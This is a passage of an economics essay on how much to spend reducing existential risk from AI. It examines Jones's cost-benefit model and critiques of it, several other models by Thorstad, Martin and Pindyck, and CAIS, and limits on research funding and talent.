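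Gordon and Loeb's 2002 result from information security gives an independent check. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, they found that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss. This limit holds for exponential curves like Jones's. For a loss of 0.6 of a year's GDP, the limit is about 2.2 percent of GDP a year for ten years.

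Counting the cost of all ten years multiplies the left side of the equation by ten. At a 1 percent risk, the first dollar then buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4 percent.

| Risk with no spending | Jones's equation | The same equation with all ten years charged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP a year | 0 |
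| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 54.5% | 32.6% |

Jones published only the first three figures in the middle column. The others come from solving his equation with his other inputs at baseline. Some percentages appear in both columns because a tenfold risk exactly offsets a tenfold cost.

By a rough calculation, the correction also changes the simulations, so that only about 15 percent of the runs with risks up to 2 percent, and about half of those with risks up to 10 percent, would still justify any spending. The correction therefore matters most to people with low risk estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and accepts Jones's other guesses should still favour spending about a sixth of GDP, far more than anyone now spends. At 1 percent, spending is justified only if the mitigable share is larger, the value of life is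 higher or spending is more effective than he assumed. If only effectiveness changes, spending a year's GDP would have to remove more than 81 percent of the mitigable risk.

### Risks above 10 percent

Jones only considers risks up to 10 percent, although some AI researchers give estimates of 50 percent or more. Putting 50 percent into his equation gives 54.5 percent of GDP, or about $17 trillion a year for the United States. Counting all ten years of spending lowers the result to 32.6 percent, or about $10 trillion a year, which is still not a sensible budget.

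One reason is that economists estimate the value of a statistical life from choices about tiny risks. If a worker accepts $1,000 for an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death, the implied value is $10 million, but we can't infer from her choice what she would pay to avoid a 50 percent chance of death. Multiplying $10 million by 50 percent gives $5 million per person, or about 58 years of US output per head, which most people could never pay. The model limits spending to her income and treats each additional dollar she gives up as a greater loss than the last, but it still bases the value of survival on choices about small risks.

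The effectiveness figure is even less reliable at this scale. Jones assumes that the mitigable risk keeps falling along the same smooth curve, even after trillions in spending. About 1,100 people worked on AI safety in 2025. An economy that moved a third of its output into the field would run out of competent researchers, and probably of useful experiments, long before it ran out of money. The calculation also keeps the mitigable share at one half. But someone may estimate the risk at 50 percent because they think alignment is very hard, and in that case money may remove less of it.

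The model also assumes that somebody will build the dangerous AI. At a 50 percent risk, the best budget in Jones's equation still leaves a 26 percent chance that everyone dies. Most people who believed that would ask whether to build the AI at all, a question Jones considers in a separate 2024 paper.

### What counts as mitigation

In the model, the variable x is any consumption that people give up to lower the risk, not just spending on alignment research. It includes researchers' salaries, the cost of negotiating a treaty, inspecting data centres and enforcing limits on training, and the income that people lose if AI arrives later.

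Jones himself interprets mitigation this broadly. His August 2025 slides list slowing down while investing in safety research, and concentrating on narrow AI such as medical tools, as possible forms. Gilson (2026) reports in a Stanford article that Jones also imagines international agreements and institutions like those that control nuclear weapons. In *i think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans goes further and argues that the only known way to deal with the risk at present is to slow AI progress dramatically. If he is right, nearly all of x would be the cost of slowing or halting AI progress, and hardly any would go to research grants.

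Jones's model has a single curve for everything that might help, and it doesn't divide the total between laboratories and regulators. Its figure of 15.8 percent of GDP is therefore not a budget for alignment alone. Danial Lashkari points out in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that most of the measures AI researchers have proposed would also affect how AI develops. A compulsory safety test, for instance, costs money to run and also delays the product. Jones assumes that safety spending doesn't affect income growth, so his model handles research grants better than restrictions that might change that growth.

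### The case without future generations

Some of the best-known arguments for preventing extinction rest on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need that premise. They also argue that if governments treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss, they would have to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would reject. Shulman and Thornley instead use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with the same value of a statistical life that agencies apply to road safety.

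They consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they expect the package to lower the chance of one by at least 0.1 percentage points. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, this reduces each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, which across 330 million people saves 181,500 lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, for a total of $1.27 trillion. Then they assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount at 7 percent a year:

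$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

The package still passes a cost-benefit test if we count only the benefits to Americans who are already alive. They account for about 80 percent of the life-years it would save, and their share of the benefits, about $517 billion, exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits over five times the cost.

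Their example allows at most $10 billion of the $400 billion for AI safety and governance, with most of the rest going to biosecurity. But at the same cautious prices, that $10 billion would be worth spending even if it lowered the risk of an extinction that kills every American by only about 1 in 117,000.

Jones's baseline also ignores future generations. Counting one extra generation the size of the present population raises his published figure from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP, but the figure is large even without it. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) use a different model, in which a planner maximises long-run human welfare, and they also find that even a low risk of extinction justifies large safety investments. Their central result assumes that extra consumption can add only a limited amount to welfare. Without that limit, a sufficiently rich future can outweigh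 the danger, though their planner would still pay a good deal to reduce it.

### Does Covid show what people will pay?

Jones begins by comparing AI to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of the people it threatened. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP as people stayed at home and businesses closed. He suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile if AI is at least as dangerous.

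The comparison is weaker than it sounds. Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was fairly short and that few people think 4 percent was the ideal amount. If the 4 percent was a single year's loss, spreading it over the ten years of his model makes it 0.4 percent a year, or about $124 billion for an economy of $31 trillion. That is a large sum, but far below 15.8 percent of GDP.

People also knew what their sacrifices would achieve. Covid was already causing deaths they could count, and anyone who stayed at home immediately lowered her own risk. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on the paper, Chevalier (2025) stresses that the people who made the sacrifice got much of the benefit, and that a government could give vaccines to its own citizens first. A country that pays for alignment research protects everyone else as much as itself, so each government has a reason to wait for another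 to pay. The response to Covid shows that a rich society can bear a large economic loss to save lives, but it is much weaker evidence about whether voters would accept such a loss for a danger that hasn't arrived and that many of them doubt.

### Pricing lives when everyone dies together

Jones assumes that everyone dying would be as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. This extrapolates from the surveys and wage data behind the value of a statistical life, which concern people who die one at a time.

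A completely selfish person would consider extinction no worse than her own death, but anyone who cares about her descendants would consider it worse. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows that having children partly insures a family against one member's death, since the children live on, but does not protect it against everyone's death. On this reasoning, adding up individual lives understates the loss from extinction. The paper also finds that people who accept that extinction is likely become more impatient, because they are less sure of living to benefit from an investment, and this weakens their incentive to pay for prevention.

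Actual government spending suggests a far lower price per life. Chevalier looks at NASA's programme for detecting and deflecting asteroids, which can also kill everyone. She estimates that about $3 billion of US spending lowered the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population by 1.2 in 100,000. That is about $0.75 million per American life saved in expectation, a tenth of the $7.5 million that she takes as Jones's benchmark. If Jones's equation uses the lower price and the cost of all ten years is counted, no spending on AI risk is worthwhile until that risk passes about 24 percent.

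But Chevalier doesn't conclude that a life is worth less when others end at the same time. The asteroid-defence budget may be small because voters find tiny probabilities hard to judge and because other countries can rely on American spending. It is poor evidence that people don't care, since 60 percent of US adults in a 2023 survey thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority. The asteroid figure is more useful for predicting what governments will spend than for deciding what they should spend.

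### How much risk does a dollar remove?

The result depends heavily on the effectiveness of spending, which is the weakest input. When a summary of Jones's paper appeared on a forum under the title *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* (orders of magnitude), a reader asked how much risk it assumed each dollar would remove. The paper's figure is a guess. Jones has no data showing that a year's GDP would remove half of the mitigable risk, or that half of the risk is mitigable. He acknowledges in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that the simple calculation from $100,000 per person ignores effectiveness.

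Shulman and Thornley guess that spending $400 billion would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 1 in 1,000. With Jones's baseline, the same amount would lower the risk from AI by only about 1 in 22,500. Shulman and Thornley's estimate also covers dangers other than AI, but that probably explains little of the gap. At Jones's value of life, a dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of safety on his guess. On theirs, it buys about $5 worth, even assuming the catastrophe kills only five people in nine. They have no measurements either, and instead ask the reader to imagine thousands of worlds like ours and judge whether the spending would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand.

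The shape of Jones's curve also matters at amounts governments might consider. In recent talks he has said that spending a third of 1 percent of US GDP, or $100 billion a year, is easy to justify. His curve is almost straight over that range, so the last dollar of the $100 billion removes only about 2 percent less risk than the first. But $100 billion a year is about $90 million for each of the field's 1,100 people. The first few billion could pay for experiments researchers already want to run, while the last few would have to go toward creating new institutions and training people who have never worked on the problem. A curve that fell steeply at first and then flattened could justify several billion dollars even at a 1 percent risk, without justifying anything close to 15.8 percent of GDP.

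## Does a higher risk estimate always call for more spending?

A higher risk estimate does not always call for more spending. The right budget depends on how much risk the next dollar removes, and money may barely affect a very large risk. In Jones's model, a higher risk never lowers the best budget, but only because he holds the mitigable share and the effectiveness of spending fixed while the risk changes. In practice, people often revise all of these together. A legislator who concludes that alignment is much harder than she thought might raise her risk estimate from 10 to 50 percent and cut the mitigable share from 50 percent to 5. The amount of risk that spending could remove would then fall from 5 percentage points to 2.5, even though her risk estimate is five times as high.

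### When the risk is high because alignment is hard

Survival odds give a more precise version of this point. The odds are the probability of survival divided by the probability of extinction, so a 50 percent chance of survival is odds of 1 to 1, and a 10 percent chance is 1 to 9. Suppose each unit of work multiplies the odds by the same factor. This is the same as adding a fixed amount to their logarithm, the log-odds. If p is the probability of survival and L the log-odds, then

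L = ln(p / (1 − p)), so p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᴸ) and dp/dL = p(1 − p).

The last expression is the rate at which a small piece of work raises the chance of survival. It is highest when survival and extinction are equally likely.

| Extinction risk | p(1 − p) | Gain in survival from doubling the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 0.09 | 4.7 points |
| 50% | 0.25 | 16.7 points |
| 90% | 0.09 | 8.2 points |
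| 99% | 0.0099 | 1.0 point |

Work that adds 0.1 to the log-odds of survival raises the chance of survival by 2.5 percentage points when the extinction risk is 50 percent, 0.9 points when it is 90 percent, and 0.1 points when it is 99 percent. A small grant can therefore be expected to help about as little when extinction seems almost certain as when survival does.

Nobody has measured whether alignment research works this way. The assumption is plausible if survival requires people to solve several hard problems, since solving one does little good while the others remain. It is less plausible if safeguards work like independent layers and AI kills everyone only when they all fail. Each new layer then removes a constant fraction of the risk, so its benefit keeps growing as the risk rises. A layer that removes one hundredth of the risk lowers it by 0.1 percentage points if it starts at 10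 percent and by 0.99 points if it starts at 99 percent.

Two people with the same risk estimate can expect very different returns from alignment research. One might say 50 percent because she thinks the outcome is finely balanced. Another might say 50 percent because he can't tell whether alignment is nearly automatic, with a 1 percent risk, or nearly impossible, with a 99 percent risk. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 for her but 0.0099 for him, whichever possibility is true, so he should expect a small piece of work to achieve about a twenty-fifth of what she expects.

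Eliezer Yudkowsky applied log-odds to this question in 2022. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish summarises Yudkowsky's view that humanity is very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard, and that the right response is to maximise the log-odds of survival by adopting a mindset of "dying with dignity". Yudkowsky measures dignity in log-odds, so a project that doubles very poor odds counts for as much dignity as one that doubles even odds. This helps to explain why he still favours work that he thinks will almost certainly fail, but the two projects aren't equally good at saving lives.

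Yudkowsky also has a practical reason, which is that his picture of the problem could be wrong in some helpful way, and people could take advantage of that only if earlier work had prepared them. The arithmetic supports him up to a point. Starting from a 99 percent risk, the first doubling of the odds of survival adds 1 percentage point to the chance of survival, but the seventh adds 17. A project that looks almost useless alone could therefore matter a lot if luck or other people's work supplied the other doublings. Yudkowsky doesn't expect such luck, since he thinks surprises usually make hard engineering problems harder. He also warns against staking everything on a scheme that works only if some comforting assumption is true, because people who do this tend to make several such assumptions and end up planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist.

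In line with the curve, Yudkowsky worked hardest when he thought survival was about as likely as not, and eased off somewhat as his estimate of survival fell. Ladish grants the first two claims for the sake of argument, but finds talk of dignity depressing and doubts that it would help him improve the odds. In its 2024 strategy update, Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, expected to put policy and communications ahead of research. An organisation with one of the highest risk estimates in the field can therefore still move effort away from research.

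A high chance of death also makes money less useful to the person who holds it, and this raises what she will pay for safety. The economists Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, give the value of a statistical life as

(u − v) / [(1 − r)u′ + rv′],

where r is her chance of dying, u and v are her wellbeing if she lives or dies, and u′ and v′ are what one more dollar adds in each case. Extinction leaves no heirs, so v′ is zero and the value is proportional to 1/(1 − r). Under the log-odds assumption, a small piece of work lowers the risk by an amount proportional to r(1 − r). When we multiply the two, the (1 − r) cancels, and what she will pay for the work is proportional to r. She should then pay about twice as much for it at 99 percent as at 50.

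That result applies only to money she would otherwise spend after the danger has passed. Money spent on dinner or malaria treatment this year does good before the danger comes, however likely extinction is later. People in Jones's model also consume before the danger comes, so the effect doesn't justify very high budgets there.

### When other dangers come later

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that pessimism about extinction risk makes prevention less valuable to people who count future generations. Even if humanity survives this century, a pessimist expects the next to be just as dangerous.

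He starts with a simple model from the philosopher Toby Ord. Each century that humanity survives has value v, each century brings the same extinction risk r, and nothing after extinction has any value. If humanity gets through the present century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r.

Now suppose that someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk, lowering it from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of getting through the century rises by fr, so the action is worth

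fr × v/r = fv.

The value of cutting the risk by a given fraction does not depend on r. When r is higher, the same fractional cut removes more danger, but the future is shorter by the same proportion. Halving a 20 percent risk is therefore worth the same as halving a 2 percent risk, half a century of human life.

The result is worse for pessimists if the action removes a fixed amount of risk, Δ. The chance of survival then rises by Δ, and the action is worth

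Δ × v/r = Δv/r.

Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05v if the risk starts at 20 percent and 0.5v if it starts at 2 percent, so the same cut is worth a tenth as much to someone whose risk estimate is ten times higher.

Thorstad also tries more generous assumptions. Suppose the value of each century grows steadily, so that the hundredth is worth a hundred times the first. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth fv/r, where v is the present century's value and r is the risk per century. Removing a tenth of the risk is worth half of the present century's value at a 20 percent risk and five times that value at 2 percent. Growth makes reducing risk more valuable in both cases, but more so at the lower risk, because humanity is more likely to survive into the later, better centuries. Thorstad also considers an action that lowers the risk in every future century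 by a tenth. At a 20 percent risk, with no growth, this is still worth only five-ninths of the present century's value.

None of this much affects the case based on people who are already alive. Jones's typical American will have 30 years left when the danger comes, and a continuing risk of 20 percent per century would shorten that by only about one year in expectation. Thorstad accepts that benefits to living people may be enough to justify some efforts.

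People who do count future centuries usually reply that the risk won't stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has the technology to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control it. If humanity survives this period, the risk drops. In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities examined whether this idea could justify putting existential risk ahead of other causes.

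Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries with risk r in each, and the risk is much lower afterwards. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ · V,

where V is the value of a future that has reached safety. The first part is always less than one century's value. The second part is the extra chance of getting through this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, multiplied by V. The table gives Thorstad's results for removing a tenth of a 20 percent risk.

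| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v |

The same formula shows when a higher risk makes reducing it more valuable. When V is very large, the second part of the formula dominates, and it is greatest when r equals 1/N. If the danger lasts only one century, removing a given fraction of the risk always becomes more valuable as the risk rises. If it lasts five centuries, the value rises only until the risk reaches 20 percent per century, because beyond that humanity is too likely to die out in one of the other four.

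Thorstad answers that we need good evidence to believe a short period of danger will be followed by near-perfect safety, and he finds the common arguments for this weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they say little about how wisdom would make the risk hundreds of times smaller. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks this century at about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all risks combined. A superintelligence that had taken over Earth could probably defeat a colony on Mars too.

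Thorstad has more respect for an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner. In Aschenbrenner's model, as people get richer they care less about extra consumption and more about staying alive, so they spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption causes the danger in this model, while most pessimists blame new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the cost to others.

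His answer has a large gap for anyone deciding how much to spend on alignment, because he leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, likewise limits his doubts to arguments that don't appeal to AI. An aligned superintelligence might prevent pandemics, wars and the construction of misaligned rivals. But it might also build a stronger successor with an alignment problem of its own, and the danger would continue.

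In the discussion below *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one reader points out that humanity's long survival shows the risk used to be low. The reader argues that if the risk has risen recently, a later fall wouldn't be very surprising, and wants strong evidence before giving that fall less than a 10 percent chance. Another reader replies that many patterns, such as a steady upward trend or a slow oscillation, would keep the risk high for a long time. The first reader then concedes having overlooked oscillation, which weakens the case for any particular probability.

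Even a modest chance is enough to change the result, however. Suppose a donor gives a 10 percent chance to a danger that lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.1 percent, and a 90 percent chance to constant risk. Removing a tenth of this century's 20 percent risk is then worth

0.10 × 16v + 0.90 × 0.1v ≈ 1.7v,

which is 17 times what it would be worth if she were certain of constant risk. Matthew Rendall makes a related point against Thorstad in *Extinction risk and longtermism*. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, and Yew-Kwang Ng thought this at least ten times too high. Those risks imply expected futures of about 1,000 and 10,000 years. Someone who finds them equally credible should expect about 5,500 years, which corresponds to a constant risk of 0.018 percent a year, much closer to Ng's figure. Thorstad's formulas are correct, but they lower the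 value of preventing an AI catastrophe substantially only for someone who is nearly sure that great danger will continue long afterwards.

### When there are several catastrophes to prevent

AI isn't the only danger that competes for a government's money. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that when the costs are large compared with the whole economy, a government can choose wrongly by doing a separate cost-benefit analysis for each catastrophe and preventing every one that passes.

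In the paper's simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date, and each will halve consumption. Society can prevent either one by giving up 35 percent of its consumption, both today and at that date. It would give up as much as 40 percent to prevent one, so preventing either alone is worthwhile. But it would give up at most 60 percent to prevent both, not 80, because people who have already made one large sacrifice find the next one more painful.

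Martin and Pindyck measure wellbeing as minus one divided by consumption, added up over the two dates. Higher numbers, meaning those closer to zero, are better:

- Prevent neither: −(1/1 + 1/0.25) = −5
- Prevent one: −(1/0.65 + 1/0.325) ≈ −4.62
- Prevent both: −(1/0.4225 + 1/0.4225) ≈ −4.73

Society should prevent exactly one, even though the two are identical. For larger sets of catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck find that benefits add while costs multiply. Let B be the benefit of preventing a catastrophe and K the cost, both as proportional changes in wellbeing. If society is going to prevent the first catastrophe, it should also prevent the second only if

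B₂/K₂ > 1 + B₁.

In the example, B is about 0.67 and K about 0.54 for each catastrophe. The ratio of B to K is 1.24, below the required 1.67. The second project would have needed a ratio of only 1 if it were considered alone.

In principle, a government has to compare every combination of projects, because starting with the most valuable one and working down the list can lead to the wrong plan. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes. If society can prevent only one, it should prevent the first, but the best plan overall is to prevent the second and third and accept the first. The exception is when each percentage cut in consumption hurts people by the same amount, however much they have already lost, in which case separate cost-benefit tests give the right answer.

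Martin and Pindyck also apply the method to rough estimates for seven dangers: a mega-virus, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Under one common assumption about how much people dislike large losses, society should prevent five of the dangers and accept climate catastrophe and earthquakes. If that dislike is stronger, society should prevent climate catastrophe but accept bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. AI isn't on the list, and Martin and Pindyck describe the numbers as speculative.

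Their result matters little at current levels of spending. Shulman and Thornley's whole package would cost about 0.13 percent of US GDP a year, so paying to prevent both AI disasters and pandemics would hardly change what a dollar is worth to taxpayers. The result matters much more for budgets like the 15.8 percent of GDP that Jones's corrected equation gives at a 10 percent risk. On his assumptions, after people give up that much consumption, losing another dollar hurts them about 41 percent more. A legislator who raises her risk estimates for AI, pandemics and nuclear war together therefore shouldn't add up the three budgets she would have chosen separately.

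Other catastrophes can also change the benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe. In Martin and Pindyck's example, society would pay 33 percent of consumption to prevent one catastrophe, but 40 percent if a second also threatens, because the second would make people poorer and they would value each remaining dollar more. But other lethal dangers reduce the number of lives that prevention saves. If there is a 50 percent chance that something else will kill everyone in the same period, removing the risk from AI saves half as many lives in expectation.

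### When a higher estimate does raise the budget

Whether a higher risk estimate calls for more spending depends on why the estimate rose. If someone becomes more confident that a company will build superintelligence, but doesn't change her mind about how hard alignment is, she should usually want more alignment research. Let b be the chance that somebody builds it and q the chance of extinction if they do. Under the log-odds assumption, a small amount of research lowers the total risk in proportion to b × q(1 − q). Raising b from 40 to 80 percent doubles this reduction. Raising q from 10 to 50 percent nearly triples it, but raising q from 50 to 90 percent cuts it by almost two thirds.

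Most published estimates are below 50 percent, and in that range a higher estimate usually supports more spending. If we treat the whole estimate as q, raising it from the 5 percent median of the 2023 AI Impacts survey to the 10 percent median of 2024 increases q(1 − q) from 0.0475 to 0.09. The higher estimate supports more spending only if it also exceeds the risk at which the first dollar is worth spending, which is about 2.4 percent in Jones's corrected equation.

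Someone who counts only people alive today can mostly ignore later centuries. For someone whose budget depends on counting future generations, a higher risk estimate supports that budget best when she expects the danger to pass soon. The country must also be able to afford the extra research without cutting deeply into consumption that other large projects have already reduced, which is easy at 2026 levels of spending.

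## What does another dollar or researcher achieve, and when is it best spent?

Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe. We can observe only one world, and the absence of a catastrophe so far is little evidence of which grants helped. Funders therefore use indirect measures, such as the number of researchers a programme produces or the share of applications they turn down.

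### Counting research years

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, commissioned some of the most detailed models of this kind in 2023. They cover programmes that draw students and professional researchers into the field, and they measure results in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year's work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop deliberately misleading inputs from fooling a model. The modellers count a professor's year as ten of these and a PhD student's or engineer's as a tenth of one. A year of work on trojans, hidden behaviours set off by a secret trigger, also counts as ten, because CAIS considers that subject ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness.

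For each participant, the calculation is

role × ability × sum over the career of (time on research × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI).

The benefit of a programme is this total with the programme minus the total without it.

CAIS's simplest example is an invented programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist and would otherwise do nothing relevant to safety. They start work in two years and retire 58 years later, so the programme produces

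10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years, or 58 per $1 million.

This example assumes that work in 2080 is as useful as work today. CAIS's full models discount research by 20 percent for each year of delay, because people who enter a young field early influence everyone who follows. With that discount, a 58-year career is worth about 2.9 years of present work, and the programme produces 2.9 research years per $1 million, a twentieth of the undiscounted figure. A donor who expects dangerous AI in five years gets almost the same result without any discount, because the students would have only three years to work.

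Other people think later research is worth more, because researchers will have more advanced models to study. If the value of a research year rises 20 percent with each year of delay, one today is worth the same as 0.23 of a research year eight years from now. On CAIS's assumption, it is worth the same as six research years eight years from now.

| Programme | Cost | Research years | Research years per $1 million |
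|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at a large AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
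| Paying a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Paying a talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

CAIS credits the scientist with 84 research years for one year of work because it assumes that she is ten times as able as the average researcher and that her topic is ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. For the Atlas Fellowship, the modellers started with 340 research years per $1 million. Adjusting for productivity, people leaving AI and the time discount cut that to 4.7, partly because the participants were so young.

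The social event has by far the highest estimate because it was cheap, many of the guests were professors, and CAIS guessed that the evening would move their later research very slightly towards safety. If it didn't change anyone's research, the right figure is zero. A donor also couldn't get 29,000 research years by spending $1 million on such events, because there is a limited number of professors to invite.

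CAIS's modellers describe most of the inputs as first-pass guesses and don't want anyone to treat the results as conclusive. The models are most useful for comparing similar programmes, because the same errors affect the estimate for each. A donor can't use them to find out how much a research year lowers the risk of extinction.

### What rejected applications show

Acceptance rates are easier to find. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 19 percent of proposals in one 2021 round and 54 percent in another. The FTX Future Fund accepted about 4 percent, and the UK's Alignment Project accepted at most 7.5 percent in its first round.

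A low acceptance rate could mean that good projects are going without money, or that the fund attracted many weak applications. To judge what another dollar would achieve, a donor needs to know how good the best rejected applications were, and funds rarely publish that. A 2026 estimate for donors put AI safety nonprofits' spending at about $1 billion a year. Its author thought that good opportunities remained but were several times worse than the average funded project, and that doubling donations would roughly halve the value of an extra dollar.

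### Why each extra dollar does less

That guess fits a theoretical argument that Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford, made in 2014 about problems of unknown difficulty. Suppose nobody knows whether a problem needs a thousand years of work or a million. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range, going from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work is as likely to solve the problem as going from 10,000 to 100,000, though the second step takes ten times as much work. The chance of success then rises with the logarithm of the work done, and the value of one more year is inversely proportional to the total so far.

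To put this in symbols, let R be the work already done on a problem that remains unsolved, and M the most it could need. The chance of having solved it by the time the total reaches x is

P(x) = ln(x/R) / ln(M/R), so dP/dx = 1 / [x · ln(M/R)].

The technical safety field has done roughly 3,000 researcher-years of work, judging by its headcount and growth rate. If solving alignment takes between 3,000 and 3 million researcher-years, each doubling of the field's total work adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. The next 1,000 researcher-years would add 4.2 points. After the field has done 30,000, another 1,000 would add less than half a point.

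These figures suggest much higher returns than Jones's model does. At CAIS's price of $500,000 per scientist, the next 1,000 researcher-years cost $500 million. If unsolved alignment carries a 20 percent risk of extinction and solving it eliminates that risk, this spending lowers the risk by 0.8 percentage points. In Jones's model, the same spending lowers the same 20 percent risk by about 0.0001 percentage points, some 7,000 times less.

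The logarithmic estimate is probably too optimistic. It assumes that $500 million can hire 1,000 researchers as good as those already in the field, that they finish their work in time, and that AI companies use what they find. But Jones's nearly straight curve probably understates what the first few billion dollars could do. The right figure could lie almost anywhere between the two, and all of that uncertainty carries over into the results of a cost-benefit model.

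Returns don't diminish smoothly at every scale. A new laboratory with two employees may achieve very little until it can afford ten employees and a cluster of chips. If alignment needs a known amount of work, say 20,000 researcher-years, the last thousand would be worth far more than the first.

### What money can't buy quickly

Money achieves little when something else is scarce, such as experienced researchers who can mentor newcomers. Suppose each mentor can supervise four people. If a donor funds 40 newcomers in a field with five available mentors, 20 will be supervised and the other 20 will mostly have to teach themselves. Training more mentors would help, but that takes years.

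Much of the recent evidence suggests that experienced people are scarcer than money. MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, reports that applications to its fellowship grow by about 80 percent a year, while the number of people who end up doing research grows by only 25 percent. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. Most of that team works or trained at Anthropic, where money is presumably less of a problem than at a small nonprofit. Coefficient Giving and Hazell both report that grantmakers are short of colleagues too.

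More money can partly relieve a shortage of talent. A funder could pay senior researchers to supervise, or offer salaries that draw experienced engineers away from capability research. But such spending works slowly. One career calculator puts a newcomer's output at 30 percent of a full researcher's for the first two years and 70 percent for the next two. By that estimate, someone with 3.6 years to work before AI transforms the field would contribute about 1.7 years of a full researcher's output.

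Compute is probably a tighter limit inside the companies, where safety teams compete for chips with teams that train new products. A donor can't do much about that except pay for outside researchers' compute.

### When alignment research speeds up capabilities

Some alignment research also makes AI more powerful, which can cancel part of its benefit. The most debated example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the first model trains to produce answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues developed the method in 2017, partly as a step towards alignment. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT later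 that year. By one count, preprints on the method rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025.

Critics say this work by safety researchers helped turn language models into a product, which brought in the investment and competition that now make AI harder to control. Christiano replied in 2023 that companies would soon have found this method or something similar, so his work changed the timing very little. He also thought researchers needed to try the simplest approach before they could study its failures and work on better ones. Both sides can cite ChatGPT's success, and they disagree mainly about how long the method would have taken to appear without safety researchers.

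The length of that delay matters because the field, with about 600 technical staff, does ten researcher-years of work every six days. If a team of ten works for a year and makes dangerous AI arrive more than six days sooner, the rest of the field loses more research time than the team added. A funder who considers only the quality of the team's safety results will overlook this lost time. The team can still be worth funding if its results are much better than average, or if every company adopts them.

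### Early work and late work

Toby Ord argued in 2014 that the best time for a piece of work depends on its kind. Research on the details of a danger is often best done late, because people who work decades ahead can't see what the danger will look like and may solve the wrong problem. Work that sets a field's direction is best done early, since changing course gets harder once many people have committed to it. Recruiting and training should also come early, because each new researcher can recruit others. Some research also has to happen in sequence, with each result building on the last, so spending more money later can't speed it up. Ord advised putting more effort into direction, skills and growth over the following decade, and moving towards direct research afterwards. That decade has passed, so for anyone who expects dangerous AI soon, his reasoning supports direct research today.

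Cotton-Barratt argued in 2015 that uncertainty about when dangerous AI will arrive favours early work. If it comes soon, only early work can help, and few people will have done any. If it comes late, many others will have joined by then, so each person's contribution will matter less.

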